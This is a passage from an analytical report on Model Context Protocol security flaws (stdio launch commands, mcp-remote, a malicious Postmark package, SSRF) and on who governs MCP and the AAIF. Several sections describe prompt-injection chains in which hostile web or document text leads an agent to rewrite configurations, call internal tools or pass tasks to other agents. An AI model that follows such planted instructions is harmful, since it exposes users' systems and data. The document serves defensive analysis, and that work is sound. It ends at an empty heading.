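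The number of systems at risk is much less certain. OX Security reports observing more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers and estimates that there are up to 200,000 vulnerable instances in total. Tom's Hardware kept OX's wording of "up to 200,000", but bdtechtalks merged the two figures in *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, which refers to more than 200,000 public servers.

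Even among the 7,000 public servers, a stranger could take over only those that start other programs over stdio using a configuration that outsiders can influence.

OX also submitted an entry it calls a "malicious trial balloon" to 11 MCP registries, and nine accepted it. That fits with how little most registries check before publication, but it doesn't show how many people would have installed the entry. Weak registry checks are also a separate problem from the launch command, because a malicious local server can do harm as soon as someone starts it, even if the SDK has checked the command.

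OX sells protection against the weakness it described and announced new detection features for its customers alongside the findings, so it had a commercial reason to stress the scale of the problem. The evidence for the individual vulnerabilities is stronger. Three of the affected products have fixes, and one of OX's sharpest critics accepts that the vulnerabilities are real.

### The maintainers' reply

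According to Bucknall and colleagues, Anthropic answered that MCP treats a client's configuration as trusted input, so the host application's developer must protect it. The MCP project then clarified its security policy along these lines. Summarizing the policy, the maintainers write that a malicious server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run". They add that the stdio transport is not a sandbox, and that anyone who runs local servers with reduced privileges must enforce the isolation themselves.

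The maintainers already held this position before OX's disclosure. Cantina quotes their meeting notes from 31 March 2026, about two weeks earlier: "STDIO = arbitrary local binary execution." Microsoft had similarly defended AutoRun as documented behaviour that worked by design.

The reply is right that the mistake in most of these products was in the developers' own code. Passing text from a public web form to any function that starts programs is a serious error, with or without MCP. Cursor's makers also fixed their vulnerability without any change to the protocol, which shows that a host can use stdio and still protect its configuration.

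But many separate teams made the same error. Developers use an SDK so that they don't have to study every detail, and a field in a settings form doesn't look like a way to run commands. The launch mechanism is therefore a design weakness in the SDKs, which each of these products inherited and then exposed through its own mistake.

### Other tools that run configured commands

Hirschberg (2026) argued in *If "stdio" is a Vulnerability, So Is "git clone"* that OX had singled out MCP for a pattern found throughout software development. He is the technology chief of ARMO, another security company. His closest parallel is Jupyter, a program for running code in notebooks. Since about 2015, Jupyter has read files that specify a program and its arguments, then started the program without checking what it is.

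He argued that the useful question is what stands between the configuration file and the command. Four of his examples show the range:

| Tool | What it runs | Protection, as Hirschberg described it in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| direnv, which prepares a project's settings | Commands in a project file | The user approves the exact contents, and any edit requires new approval |
| Visual Studio Code tasks | Commands set to run when a folder opens | The user trusts the folder once |
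| MCP over stdio, in Claude Desktop and Cursor | The configured server | The user approves each server and restarts the client |
| npm install scripts | Commands in a package | None, unless the user turns scripts off |

MCP is in the middle of this ranking. The comparison shows that its design is ordinary, not that it is safe. Install scripts were just as ordinary, and the Shai-Hulud worms spread through them. npm began blocking install scripts by default three months after Hirschberg wrote.

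Hirschberg concedes that agents have changed the problem. The older tools relied on a person reading a file before a program acted on it. A coding agent can write such a file for any of these tools within seconds of reading a hostile web page. He prefers direnv's rule, under which approval lapses when the file's contents change. That rule would have stopped the attack on Cursor at the third step if the agent couldn't grant the approval itself.

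### Weighing the proposed fix

OX suggested two changes to the official SDKs and said either would protect every product built on them. One was a list of permitted commands. A handful of programs such as `python`, `node`, `npx` and `docker` start most local servers, so the list would break fairly little. But each of these programs can run whatever code it receives, so the protection would be fairly limited. OX found that Upsonic already had such a list and that an attacker could get around it by passing arguments to `npx` or `npm`.

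The other proposal was manifest-only execution. Each server's author would publish a manifest, a file describing how to start the server, and clients would start only verified servers. Visitors to the website in the earlier example could then no longer enter their own commands.

Bucknall and colleagues point out that this change would have broken the launch process for every existing stdio server until its author published a manifest, including abandoned servers, companies' private servers and scripts that developers had just written. Someone would also have to verify the servers. A manifest shows where a server comes from but not what it does, so an attacker who could still edit the configuration might choose a verified server designed to run commands.

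The protection also would not have been immediate, contrary to OX's claim. Products would have received it only when their developers installed the new SDK, and the ActiveX library flaw of 2009 showed that this can take months.

A middle option would build on Cantina's advice that products keep a catalogue of approved servers and let users pick from it, while the product looks up the command internally. The SDKs could make this the normal way to start a server and move free-form commands to a separate, clearly labelled function. Existing code could keep working for a while with a warning. This would probably prevent the web-form mistake with much less disruption than compulsory manifests, although it wouldn't help against an approved server that later turned malicious. Formally, any such change was for MCP's lead maintainers to decide, not Anthropic.

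### Consent before a local installation

MCP's maintainers had already addressed one way for a bad command to reach a user's computer, through the buttons on many websites that install an MCP server in one click. den.dev's *Visual Studio Code And The MCP Installation Prompt* describes how clicking such a button in early versions of Visual Studio Code added the server and immediately ran its command. A button labelled as a calendar tool could have run a command that also copied the user's private keys.

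After the editor's developers added a confirmation prompt, Den Delimarsky, who runs that site, proposed making one compulsory for all clients. The proposal, known as SEP-1024, dates from July 2025 and now has final status. Delimarsky (2025), in *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation*, sets out what a client that supports one-click installation MUST do before it runs anything:

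- show the exact command, in full and with all its arguments
- warn that running it may be dangerous
- wait for the user's explicit approval, and let the user cancel

The rule required no change to servers or to the messages they exchange, so it avoided the main drawback of OX's proposal, but it is also much narrower. A confirmation prompt would not help with the web-interface vulnerabilities that OX found, because the person filling in the form is the attacker and would approve the command. In the Windsurf case nobody clicks on anything, so a prompt would help only if it appeared whenever the configuration changed, no matter who or what changed it.

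Delimarsky also expected some users to approve malicious commands despite the warning. In his post on the editor's prompt, he recalled that Windows users click through warnings about unsigned programs. He thought running local servers in a sandbox would bring the biggest improvement. A prompt is still clearly better than silent installation, because it gives careful users something to inspect.

### A coding error in a shared connector

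Everyone agrees that the flaw in mcp-remote is a bug, which makes this case simpler than those where that is disputed. The npm package lets clients built for local servers connect to remote ones. JFrog, a software security company, found the vulnerability, CVE-2025-6514. CloudTweaks (2026) reports that the package had been downloaded more than 437,000 times when the flaw was disclosed, which is not a count of users.

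When a remote server requires a login, it sends the client the address of the login page, and mcp-remote opens that address in the user's browser. A crafted address could inject a command into the operating system, according to the official description of the flaw quoted by 8kSec. Connecting to a malicious server was therefore enough to let its owner run commands on the user's computer.

This was an implementation bug, because MCP's rules allow a server to supply the address, but a client can follow those rules and still handle the address safely. The bug belongs to the registry layer because developers got the connector ready-made from npm, and everyone who had a faulty version inherited the flaw. The official record describes a possible attack but doesn't report an actual one.

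Version 0.1.16 of mcp-remote fixed the bug without changing MCP, and well-behaved servers could keep working. With stdio, by contrast, the behaviour that OX wanted to restrict also starts every legitimate local server.

The MCP project has a procedure that can limit this kind of inheritance. The official SDKs often share patterns, so when someone reports a vulnerability in one, its maintainers check with the maintainers of the others. They try to release all the fixes together, because attackers could otherwise learn from the first fix where to look in the remaining SDKs. The procedure does not coordinate fixes for independent connectors such as mcp-remote.

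### A trusted package that turned malicious

The Postmark case involved deliberately harmful code rather than a coding error. Postmark is a service that sends email for other companies' software. Someone unconnected with the company published an npm package that let agents send email through Postmark. According to Postmark's account, which Bucknall and colleagues cite, the package "built trust over 15 versions" before its author secretly added code that sent a blind copy of emails to an outside server.

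This is the clearest case of actual harm among the three, because the added code disclosed private messages without the senders' knowledge. The failure was again in the registry layer. The code reached users through an ordinary update and did damage because they had given the package delegated access to their email service.

The protections that the maintainers and OX debated would have done little here. Under SEP-1024, a user sees the command that installs a server, but that command can stay the same while the code it downloads changes. A manifest could also have correctly described how to start the package. Even an expert who had read the code of the first 15 versions would have found nothing wrong.

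Pinning the version would have protected existing users until they upgraded. A rule limiting which outside addresses could receive email would have helped more, because it would have applied to any version.

MCP itself contributed little to the failure. An ordinary npm email library could have copied messages to an extra recipient in the same way. But a developer who calls an email library writes the surrounding code and may notice the extra recipient in tests, while an agent's user usually sees only a report that the message was sent.

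### One flaw in five unrelated servers

In October 2026, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* that Google, JPMorgan, the database company Weaviate, France's digital directorate and the city government of Tangerang, Indonesia, had repaired the same type of weakness. Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher, had reported all five cases.

The weakness is server-side request forgery, which Padilla had also found in a tool that would fetch any address it was given. An MCP server often runs inside a company's network, so anyone who can direct the agent can use the server to access internal systems that can't be reached from outside.

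Google's toolbox cleaned the values that users supplied but didn't properly control redirects, according to *CVE-2026-14540 Detail*, the entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). An address that looked acceptable could therefore forward the request to an internal one. Google's fix checks the IP address that a domain name resolves to and guards against names that switch to a different address after the check.

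Mohiuddin had predicted in May that teams with no code or owner in common would all make this mistake, and he took the five fixes as confirmation that the problem is structural. The fixes show that the mistake is easy to make, but not that MCP causes it. The Amazon project that JPMorgan adapted its server from followed the protocol without having the flaw, because it never fetched the caller's address. Another tool in JPMorgan's server also followed the protocol and avoided the flaw by checking addresses against an approved list.

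The fault therefore lay in each team's own server code. The five teams made the same mistake independently, like the students who wrote separate programs in 1986, and it didn't spread between them. Only people who installed a flawed server, such as Google's toolbox, inherited it. Stanciuc reports fixes rather than attacks, though Mohiuddin says five US federal servers still have unresolved findings, including one that handles veterans' claims.

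Mohiuddin also thinks that such a flaw could become one step in an attack that passes from agent to agent. Publishing as Syed, he set out the sequence in a June draft for the IETF, Syed (2026), *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*:

1. An agent reads a hostile instruction in a document or web page.
2. The instruction makes it call an MCP tool that reaches an internal service.
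3. The agent delegates a task to a second agent through A2A, and the second agent trusts it.
4. The second agent deals with an outside company in the first agent's name.

He calls this protocol pivoting. An earlier paper, *Protocol Pivoting* (2026), also describes the reverse route, in which a malicious agent poses as a trusted one over A2A to gain access to MCP tools. The concern is reasonable because a check built into one protocol may not apply after the task moves to another. But the draft presents the sequence as a subject for further analysis. The five repaired flaws make the second step more plausible, but each concerns a single server, so they provide no evidence about the third. The laboratory worms are still the best evidence of instructions passing between agents.

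### Which failures get reported

Popular protocols attract more researchers. Hirschberg suspects that OX concentrated on MCP because Anthropic's name draws attention. A flaw in widely used MCP software is also likely to get a CVE number and press coverage, while the same flaw in one company's private connector usually gets neither. A count of published vulnerabilities would therefore make MCP look more dangerous than custom connectors even if the two were equally safe.

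Other failures are missing from public records because nobody notices them or wants to publicise them. A sender sees no obvious sign that an email has been blind-copied to an attacker. A company that discovers its data was stolen may not know that an agent was involved, and may not have to announce the theft. Outages caused by a withdrawn server or a breaking update seldom appear in vulnerability databases, because they involve no attacker.

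Reports also lack a count of the servers examined. Mohiuddin's five cases would be less surprising if the weakness is common. BlueRock Security analysed more than 7,000 MCP servers and found a similar exposure in 36.7% of them, according to CloudTweaks. If that rate held for the servers Mohiuddin examined, he would have needed to test only about 14 to find five. CloudTweaks cautions that BlueRock's figure covers one pattern in one collection of servers and is not an industry-wide rate.

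The stdio dispute has the same gap. OX made more than 30 disclosures to individual projects, but a list of failures isn't enough to estimate how often developers avoid them. Researchers would have to randomly sample products that start stdio servers and count how many let outsiders influence the configuration.

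## Who controls agent protocol standards

MCP's two lead maintainers had the final say on whether its official SDKs would restrict which programs a stdio entry could start, as OX Security wanted. They are among the eight people who vote on changes to the MCP specification, and either can overrule the rest. Since December 2025, the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) has hosted MCP. The AAIF is part of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts many open-source projects. Eight companies hold nearly all the seats on the AAIF's governing bodies.

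Charters and governance rules are good evidence of who has formal power, such as a veto, but they don't show how, or how often, people use it.

### The eight people who decide on MCP

Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP) governance rules, maintainers look after one part of the project, such as an SDK. Core maintainers decide what goes into the specification and can overturn a maintainer's decision by majority vote. The lead maintainers can veto any decision and can appoint or remove core maintainers. The project calls their role "Benevolent Dictator for Life", an open-source term for a founder who keeps final authority over decisions.

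Both current leads of Model Context Protocol, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, work for Anthropic. The project's *Contributor Ladder* describes lead as a founding role that is held for life and that nobody can be promoted into. But Delimarsky was a core maintainer until April 2026, when Model Context Protocol (2026) announced his new role, so the leads can bring in someone new.

The other six voters include employees of Amazon Web Services (AWS), OpenAI and Anthropic. In October 2026, Bucknall and colleagues found that everyone in MCP's leadership worked for one of the eight companies with a top-tier AAIF membership. Formally, each role in MCP belongs to a person, not a company. People keep their roles after changing jobs, and maintainers have to put the project's interests above their employer's.

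Only a lead maintainer can propose a change to the governance rules. Two thirds of the eight core maintainers must then approve it, and so must LF Projects, the Linux Foundation company that MCP legally belongs to. The two leads are core maintainers themselves and choose the others, but they still need at least four of the other six to agree. Bucknall and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the leads' control when they write that only two people can decide to make the leadership more accountable.

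A lead can lose the role if the core maintainers determine that the lead is unable to continue serving. Anyone, including a lead, can also lose a role for breaking the code of conduct or for long inactivity. The rules contain no procedure for removing a lead whose decisions are unpopular.

### How a proposal becomes a rule

A substantial change to MCP starts as a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP), a document describing the change and the reasons for it. In July 2025, maintainers regularly went through the proposals and marked some for sponsorship (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Authors now need support earlier, because under Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines*, formal review begins only after a working group, which covers one area such as transports, has agreed to sponsor the proposal. The core maintainers can also sponsor proposals, but generally only their own.

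A proposal's author also needs a working prototype. Under what appears to be a newer version of Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines*, more than half of all core maintainers, or five of the eight, must then approve the proposal in a recorded seven-day vote. Abstaining doesn't count as support, so a proposal with four votes for and none against goes back for revision. At least three of the eight voters work for Anthropic.

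### What a seat on the AAIF provides

The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) controls its own budget and decides which new projects to admit, but it doesn't vote on the MCP specification. It started with three projects: MCP, the agent framework goose from the payments company Block, and OpenAI's AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding agents. It had eight platinum members at launch: AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025).

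A2A joined the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026, so the two main agent protocols now have the same host. By 22 October, the foundation had ten projects, including agentgateway, Agent Router, Agent Skills from Anthropic, Open Responses from OpenAI, OpenEnv from Hugging Face and OpenSandbox from Alibaba (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Neither Hugging Face nor Alibaba is a platinum member, so smaller members and outsiders can get a project accepted.

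Seats depend on the membership tier:

| Tier | Fee for existing Linux Foundation members | Governing Board | Technical Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000 | One seat each | One seat each |
| Gold | $200,000 | One seat shared by the whole tier | None |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, by number of employees | None | None |
| Associate (nonprofits, universities, governments) | Free | None | None |

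The Agentic AI Foundation had 305 members in October (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Its board has nine seats, and the 297 members outside the platinum tier share at most one of them. A company can't simply pay for more influence, because the charter limits the platinum tier to eight members and the foundation's price list marks it as unavailable. The foundation's *Governing Board* page lists eight people and nobody from Block, so Block's seat may have been vacant at the time.

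The charter also gives some platinum members a temporary veto. Bucknall and colleagues report that for a three-year "startup period", any platinum member that has contributed a project can block charter amendments, new rules or policies, a higher platinum cap and the admission of further projects. They name Anthropic, Block and OpenAI as the holders. If the period began at the launch, it ends in December 2028.

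Some people hold more than one role. One of MCP's lead maintainers chairs the Technical Committee, a core maintainer co-chairs it, and Nick Cooper of OpenAI, a core maintainer, sits on both the committee and the board.

The foundation is partly open. According to Nalley (2026) in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, anyone can watch the Technical Committee's meetings, and members of every tier can join working groups on subjects such as security and identity, which are separate from MCP's own groups. The groups send proposals to the board and the committee, so smaller members can contribute to decisions they can't vote on.

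Nalley, who works for AWS and chairs the board, also credits the AAIF's neutral governance for the early success of MCP Apps, which OpenAI and Anthropic released in January 2026. MCP Apps is a shared way for tools to show forms and charts inside a conversation. Its release is good evidence that rivals can cooperate on MCP, but weaker evidence that the foundation helped them do so, because it came only seven weeks after the AAIF was formed and built on existing software.

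### Bodies that elect or draw their leaders

The IETF, which publishes OAuth and most other internet standards, has no members. Anyone can join a working group, and people take part as individuals. A working group's chair judges whether there is rough consensus, often by asking participants to hum, and a steering group gives final approval.

The IETF has an unusual way of filling its senior posts. Each year it forms a nominating committee by drawing ten people at random from volunteers who meet a participation test, such as having attended three of the last five meetings. The committee appoints the leaders, most of whom serve two-year terms. If 20 eligible participants sign a petition to remove a leader, a second randomly drawn committee can do so by a three-quarters majority.

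The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) is a closer comparison, since it is also part of the Linux Foundation and sells platinum memberships. But its gold and silver tiers can each have up to three board seats, and software developers from its projects elect two more. It also reserves an advisory body for companies that use its software without selling it. Its charter lists neutrality as a core value and rejects "pay-to-play" decisions. Bucknall and colleagues found no similar section in the AAIF's charter, and no conflict-of-interest policy.

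| | MCP | IETF | Kubernetes, CNCF's best-known project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final authority | Two lead maintainers | A steering group | A seven-member committee |
| Who chooses them | The remaining lead maintainer | A randomly drawn committee | Active contributors, by election |
| Term | Life | Usually two years | Two years |

Open rules don't guarantee that power is widely spread. Between 2010 and 2019, the most influential tenth of IETF contributors wrote 32% to 42% of the drafts, according to research that Bucknall and colleagues cite, though these people may count as influential partly because they write so many drafts. Companies also pay staff to work on IETF standards full time, and a handful of employers account for many of the key protocols. Some critics say that the IETF's confrontational style keeps nonprofit groups away.

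The paper has no equivalent figure for MCP, so it can't show which project's work is more concentrated. The clearer difference is that IETF participants can replace a leader, even if most of them work for large companies.

### The argument about legitimacy

Bucknall and colleagues argue that this structure would be a poor basis for governing important infrastructure. Their argument has six steps:

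1. A protocol becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Whoever writes the specification therefore has power over everyone who depends on it, without any official authority.
2. MCP may become critical infrastructure. Its own backers already describe it that way.
3. Technical standards settle questions of public interest, so people who never contribute to MCP still have a stake in who writes it and how.
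4. Two people with lifetime roles have the last word on MCP, eight companies dominate the AAIF, and the wider community can't remove any of them.
5. Other projects have found ways to hold their leaders to account.
6. Unhappy users can't realistically leave for a rival, because so many companies already support MCP.

They conclude that if MCP becomes critical infrastructure under the current rules, a few people will control it mainly because it spread quickly. They worry that the leads could favour their employer's products or reject a security measure their employer dislikes, though they don't accuse anyone of abusing this power.

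The documents support the fourth step well. The second is a prediction, and the phrase "critical infrastructure for AI" comes from an Anthropic executive's comment in the AAIF's launch announcement, which was partly marketing. The third step is easy to accept for security, because if a host runs an unsafe server, the person whose email leaks may never have heard of MCP.

The argument is about how MCP's leads make decisions, not whether those decisions are good. Political scientists separate the two with three terms, which Bucknall and colleagues adopt. Input legitimacy depends on whether the people affected have a say, throughput legitimacy on whether the process is open and accountable, and output legitimacy on whether the results serve people well. Bucknall and colleagues don't assess MCP's output legitimacy, and they accept that concentrated power might make the protocol more secure. Their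 argument is therefore a reason for users to want some way to challenge the leads, but not a reason to think MCP is less safe than a protocol with elected leaders would be.

One modest reform would be to adopt a rule from PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building AI models. PyTorch also has a benevolent dictator, but a large majority of its core maintainers can remove that person. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) maintainers said they based their hierarchy partly on PyTorch's, but MCP has no such rule. MCP's leads could dismiss core maintainers before they voted, so the rule would also have to protect core maintainers from dismissal.

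### The case for a small group

Small groups can act faster than open standards bodies. The IETF's open process took more than five years to standardise the defence against OAuth mix-up attacks, while MCP's maintainers began requiring clients to use it 16 months after the protocol adopted OAuth. This comparison overstates MCP's speed, because its maintainers were adopting a finished standard. Their larger changes can also be slow. The Model Context Protocol list of proposals dates the plan to make MCP stateless to June 2025, 13 months before the release that included it.

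When the Model Context Protocol maintainers defined the core group's role, they wrote that they kept the group small to "ensure coherent technical vision while the project scales". They planned to handle the workload by delegating more instead of adding core maintainers.

The internet's history partly supports the case for giving a small group a veto over a protocol. In the 1980s, delegates from national standards bodies designed a rival to the internet's protocols, called OSI. They had to reconcile so many interests that the result was extremely complex and hard to implement. By the early 1990s, many OSI committees were coordinating their work by email sent over the protocols they meant to replace. But the internet's protocols came from the open community around the IETF, not from a small group with a veto. The IETF required working code, and MCP similarly requires a prototype.

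A small group could also push through a security fix that many companies would rather avoid. This is probably the best argument for MCP's structure, although a lead can use the same authority to block a fix. The group controls only the specification, and developers decide when to update their products. Even withdrawing old features from the specification is hard. The MCP maintainers' deprecation policy quotes one of their own design principles, that removing something from the specification "is nearly impossible".

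### Whether anyone could leave

MCP's licence lets anyone who dislikes the protocol's direction fork it, which means copying it and developing the copy separately. They don't need permission, but it is difficult to persuade others to adopt the fork.

In the earlier example, 20 applications and 300 tools give 6,000 possible pairings. If two applications and 30 tools adopt a safer fork, only 60 pairings, or 1%, can use it. An application that dropped MCP for the fork would lose 270 of its 300 tools. It could support both, but it would still accept unsafe servers through MCP, so the fork would protect its users only when they chose tools that supported it.

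A fork led by several large companies would be much more likely to succeed. If Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all moved their products to it, most server developers would probably support it. That possibility gives those companies informal influence over MCP's leads. An independent researcher or a small firm can't make a comparable threat, so the freedom to fork mostly protects companies that already have seats.

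The developers of a rival protocol might also want the AAIF to host it. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Submit a Project*, applicants fill in a form and the Technical Committee reviews the project. But during the startup period, Anthropic could veto admitting a protocol that competes with MCP.

An extension is a more practical option. MCP lets developers add optional features that a client and server use only if both support them, and the maintainers encourage developers to try an idea this way first. An extension keeps all 6,000 pairings working, but its value for security is limited because developers can choose not to support it.

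### What public bodies have published

Governments have no formal role in MCP, the AAIF or the IETF. Several public and official standards bodies have started work on agents, but by late 2026 that work had produced little that developers could implement.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. Its aims include trusted adoption of agents and US dominance in the technology. Bucknall and colleagues list two results so far: a concept paper on identifying and authorising agents, and a request for information about agent security. Neither document sets requirements, and the request came out in January, before NIST announced the initiative.

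The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, has begun to develop standards for AI agents, and so has the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute. ITU standards are voluntary unless a country writes them into law, and the Chinese institute's standards would need a regulator's backing to bind companies in general.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting standards to support the EU's AI Act. These standards cover AI systems in general, not the messages between agents and tools, and companies may choose other ways to comply with the law. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has also published AI standards that are relevant to agents but not specific to them.

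For now, the IETF has more direct influence on MCP than any of these bodies, because MCP's login rules build on the IETF's OAuth standard. The Model Context Protocol roadmap also includes plans to work with two IETF groups on agent identity, though the maintainers don't treat them as firm commitments. Someone who wants to change how agents log in can therefore take part in the IETF's work without an invitation from MCP's maintainers.

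### An outsider proposes mandatory server verification

Suppose that in December 2026, a university researcher with no role in MCP starts seeking a rule that clients MUST refuse any server that an independent checker hasn't verified.

Someone who isn't a Member of the project can raise an idea straight away in its public chat or at a working group meeting, but only Members can open a request to change the specification. Becoming a Member takes two to three months of regular contributions and the support of either one core or lead maintainer, or two Members or Maintainers from different organisations. A working group's leader can also submit a non-member's proposal and name them as its author.

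Her harder task is finding a working group to sponsor her proposal. The roadmap has a priority area for agent identity and security, but the work planned there concerns how agents prove their identity, not whether servers are safe. Proposals outside the listed priorities face "a longer queue and a higher bar". If no existing group covers the subject, she can propose a new one. The maintainers close the proposal if it goes 180 days without a sponsor, though she can revive it later. She also has to build a prototype, perhaps a modified SDK that checks a list of verified servers before connecting.

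A working group can block a proposal by declining to sponsor it, four core maintainers can prevent a majority by not voting for it, and either lead maintainer can veto it alone, although leads are expected under the rules to explain their reasoning in public. The board of the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) has no vote on proposals, but it controls the foundation's budget, so it could still influence a proposal that requires checking thousands of servers, which costs money.

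The rule needs votes from five of the eight core maintainers and no objection from either lead. The next specification is due on 30 March 2027, but reviews for it close in mid-January, so September 2027 is a more realistic target.

Anyone can publish a draft at the IETF right away, as Syed did with his security considerations for MCP, but a draft has no official standing. To gain it, a working group must adopt the draft and the steering group must approve it. Even then, MCP's maintainers would be free to ignore the result.

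Even after approval, SDK maintainers would have to add the check, host developers would have to install the update, and server authors would have to submit their servers for verification. MCP's process requires a reference implementation and a conformance test before a proposal becomes final, but it doesn't require the official SDKs to support the new rule. A host developer who left out the check would break the rule but could still connect to every server.

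The researcher might get a quicker result by approaching the maker of one popular host. That company could refuse unverified servers in its next update without asking anyone at MCP, though only its own users would be safer.

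## How security requirements enter a standard and take effect

A security rule enters the MCP specification when the core maintainers approve it. Developers then have to implement the protection, someone has to switch it on, and someone has to verify that products have it. Web encryption had a specification and browser support by about 2000, but many site owners didn't switch it on for more than 15 years. MCP has had a smaller delay of the same kind, because one official SDK left a required check off by default until December 2025.

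### "Must implement" and "must use"

MCP's specification takes its capitalised requirement words from RFC 2119, which the IETF published in 1997. MUST marks an absolute requirement, SHOULD marks a weaker one, and MAY marks an optional feature. Products with an optional feature still have to work with products that lack it. The IETF told authors to use these words sparingly, mainly where products would otherwise fail to work together or could cause harm.

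A security feature that a standard marks as a MUST can still go unused. RFC 3365, the IETF's 2002 policy on strong security, distinguishes "must implement" from "must use". Every product has to include strong security so that users can turn it on when they need it, but users may leave it off, for example on a closed network. The policy goes back to a 1995 meeting in Danvers, Massachusetts, where participants agreed to build in the best security available even though some governments restricted encryption.

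The policy has a sensible basis, because a protocol's designers can't foresee everywhere people will use it. But most people never change a default. For example, infections that used AutoRun peaked ten months after Microsoft offered its fix as an optional download.

RFC 3552, from 2003, explains how to write the security section that every IETF standard must have. The section must list which attacks are out of scope, which the protocol resists and which it doesn't, and describe the risk that remains after protections are applied. Authors normally assume that an attacker controls the network but that the computers at both ends can be trusted. This assumption suits web encryption but fits agents less well, because a poisoned tool description can arrive over a properly encrypted connection from a server the user chose.

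### Why web encryption took so long

HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages, had no encryption when the IETF published version 1.0 in 1996. Anyone between the browser and the site, such as the owner of a café's Wi-Fi, could read or change a page. Netscape had already developed an encryption layer for its browser. The IETF standardized this as TLS in 1999, and in 2000 it published the specification for HTTPS, which is HTTP sent over TLS.

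Each site's owner then had to switch HTTPS on. The payment card industry required it for card transactions, but few other sites used it. According to Bucknall and colleagues, half of the most popular sites still used plain HTTP by default in 2017, and most smaller sites didn't support HTTPS at all. An owner had to buy and correctly install a certificate, which lets a browser verify that it has reached the right site. Researchers found the process too complex even for people who knew the field well. Owners who did nothing faced almost no consequences, because browsers displayed unencrypted pages without a warning.

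Three changes in quick succession altered this:

| Change | When | Who felt it |
|---|---|---|
| Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit, offers free certificates and automates their installation | From December 2015 | Mainly small sites, for which cost and effort mattered most |
| The US government requires HTTPS on all public federal websites | Ordered in June 2015, due by the end of 2016 | Federal agencies |
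| Google's Chrome browser labels unencrypted pages "Not secure" | January 2017 for pages that ask for passwords or card numbers, July 2018 for all pages | Every site without HTTPS |

HTTPS then spread quickly. Let's Encrypt reports that the share of pages Firefox loaded over HTTPS rose from 58% in June 2017 to 81% in February 2020. Google reported in October 2017 that 71 of the top 100 sites used HTTPS by default, up from 37 a year earlier.

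Nobody can say exactly how much each of the three changes contributed to this growth, because they overlapped and the browser warnings affected every group of sites. The top 100 sites could always afford a certificate, so free ones probably explain little of the jump from 37 to 71. Warnings are a better explanation, but Google had also favoured encrypted sites slightly in its search results since 2014. Browser makers also supported HTTP/2, a faster version of the protocol, only over encrypted connections, although the IETF did not require encryption. Some large sites may also have been finishing moves to encryption that they had started earlier.

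Small sites probably needed free certificates, because a warning alone would not have made HTTPS affordable. The federal mandate directly covered only a tiny part of the web, and in October 2017, ten months after the first deadline, the US Department of Homeland Security had to issue another order for agencies to use HTTPS.

### What MCP requires and what it leaves to others

Support for logins is optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and software that supports them over HTTP SHOULD follow the protocol's login rules but is not strictly required to. The rules contain many absolute requirements. For example, a server MUST reject any access token issued for a different server, and a client MUST keep tokens out of web addresses, where they could end up in logs.

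The Model Context Protocol specification sets three levels of obligation for much the same protection. *Streamable HTTP* (2026), which covers HTTP connections, makes authentication for all connections a SHOULD. The authorisation rules make it optional, and the rules on tools require "proper access controls".

| Protection | Level in the July 2026 specification |
|---|---|
| Reject tokens meant for another server | MUST, for servers that follow the login rules |
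| Check which website a request came from | MUST, for HTTP servers |
| Authenticate every connection | SHOULD, for HTTP servers |
| Accept connections only from the same computer when running locally | SHOULD, for HTTP servers |
| Let a person refuse a tool call | SHOULD |
| Isolate a local server from the rest of the computer | Left to whoever runs it |

A recommendation can later become a requirement. In earlier versions of the Model Context Protocol, the maintainers recommended, but did not require, that a server contact the user only while handling a request from that user's client. They have required this since July 2026, so a server may no longer send the user a prompt at any other time.

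The July release also gave applications more to do. Without sessions, a shop server's own basket number passes through the conversation. If hostile text gets an agent to reveal that number, an attacker could use it unless the server checks who is asking. *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) concludes that the new version shifts enforcement from the protocol to developers. This probably overstates the change, because a session number was also just a string, and careful developers already checked the user's identity separately.

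### A required check that was off by default

MCP's maintainers require servers to check which website a request came from because of an attack called DNS rebinding:

1. A developer runs an MCP server on their own computer over HTTP, without a login.
2. The developer visits an attacker's website, and the browser loads a script from it.
3. The attacker changes the website's address record to 127.0.0.1, the address every computer uses for itself.
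4. The script sends another request to what the browser still treats as the attacker's site. The request reaches the local MCP server, and the script can read the reply.

The browser attaches an `Origin` header that names the website, so the server can recognise the request as foreign and reject it. The specification has required this check (as a "MUST") since March 2025, when the maintainers introduced the current HTTP transport.

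The official TypeScript SDK contained the check, but the Model Context Protocol project's instructions described it as disabled "for backwards compatibility". The check became the default in version 1.24.0, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-66414* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database. The entry is dated 2 December 2025, more than eight months after the rule. It rates the flaw's severity at 7.6 out of 10, though only local HTTP servers without a login were exposed. A change submitted by pcarleton (2026) added automatic protection to the Go SDK in February 2026.

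The TypeScript SDK's maintainers had implemented the protection, in the IETF's sense of the word, but left it off by default. The MUST applies to servers, not SDKs, so a developer who built a server with the default settings broke the rule, probably without realising it.

Servers that are already running can also fail to enforce a rule. The developer of a testing tool on PyPI sent requests with a hostile `Origin` header to five well-known public servers. The Microsoft, AWS, Cognition and GitMCP servers accepted the requests, and Cloudflare's refused them. The risk to users was probably small, because these servers offer public documentation that an attacker could read anyway. The maintainers also don't define which origins are invalid, so an operator could argue that every origin is valid for a public server.

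### What the conformance suite tests

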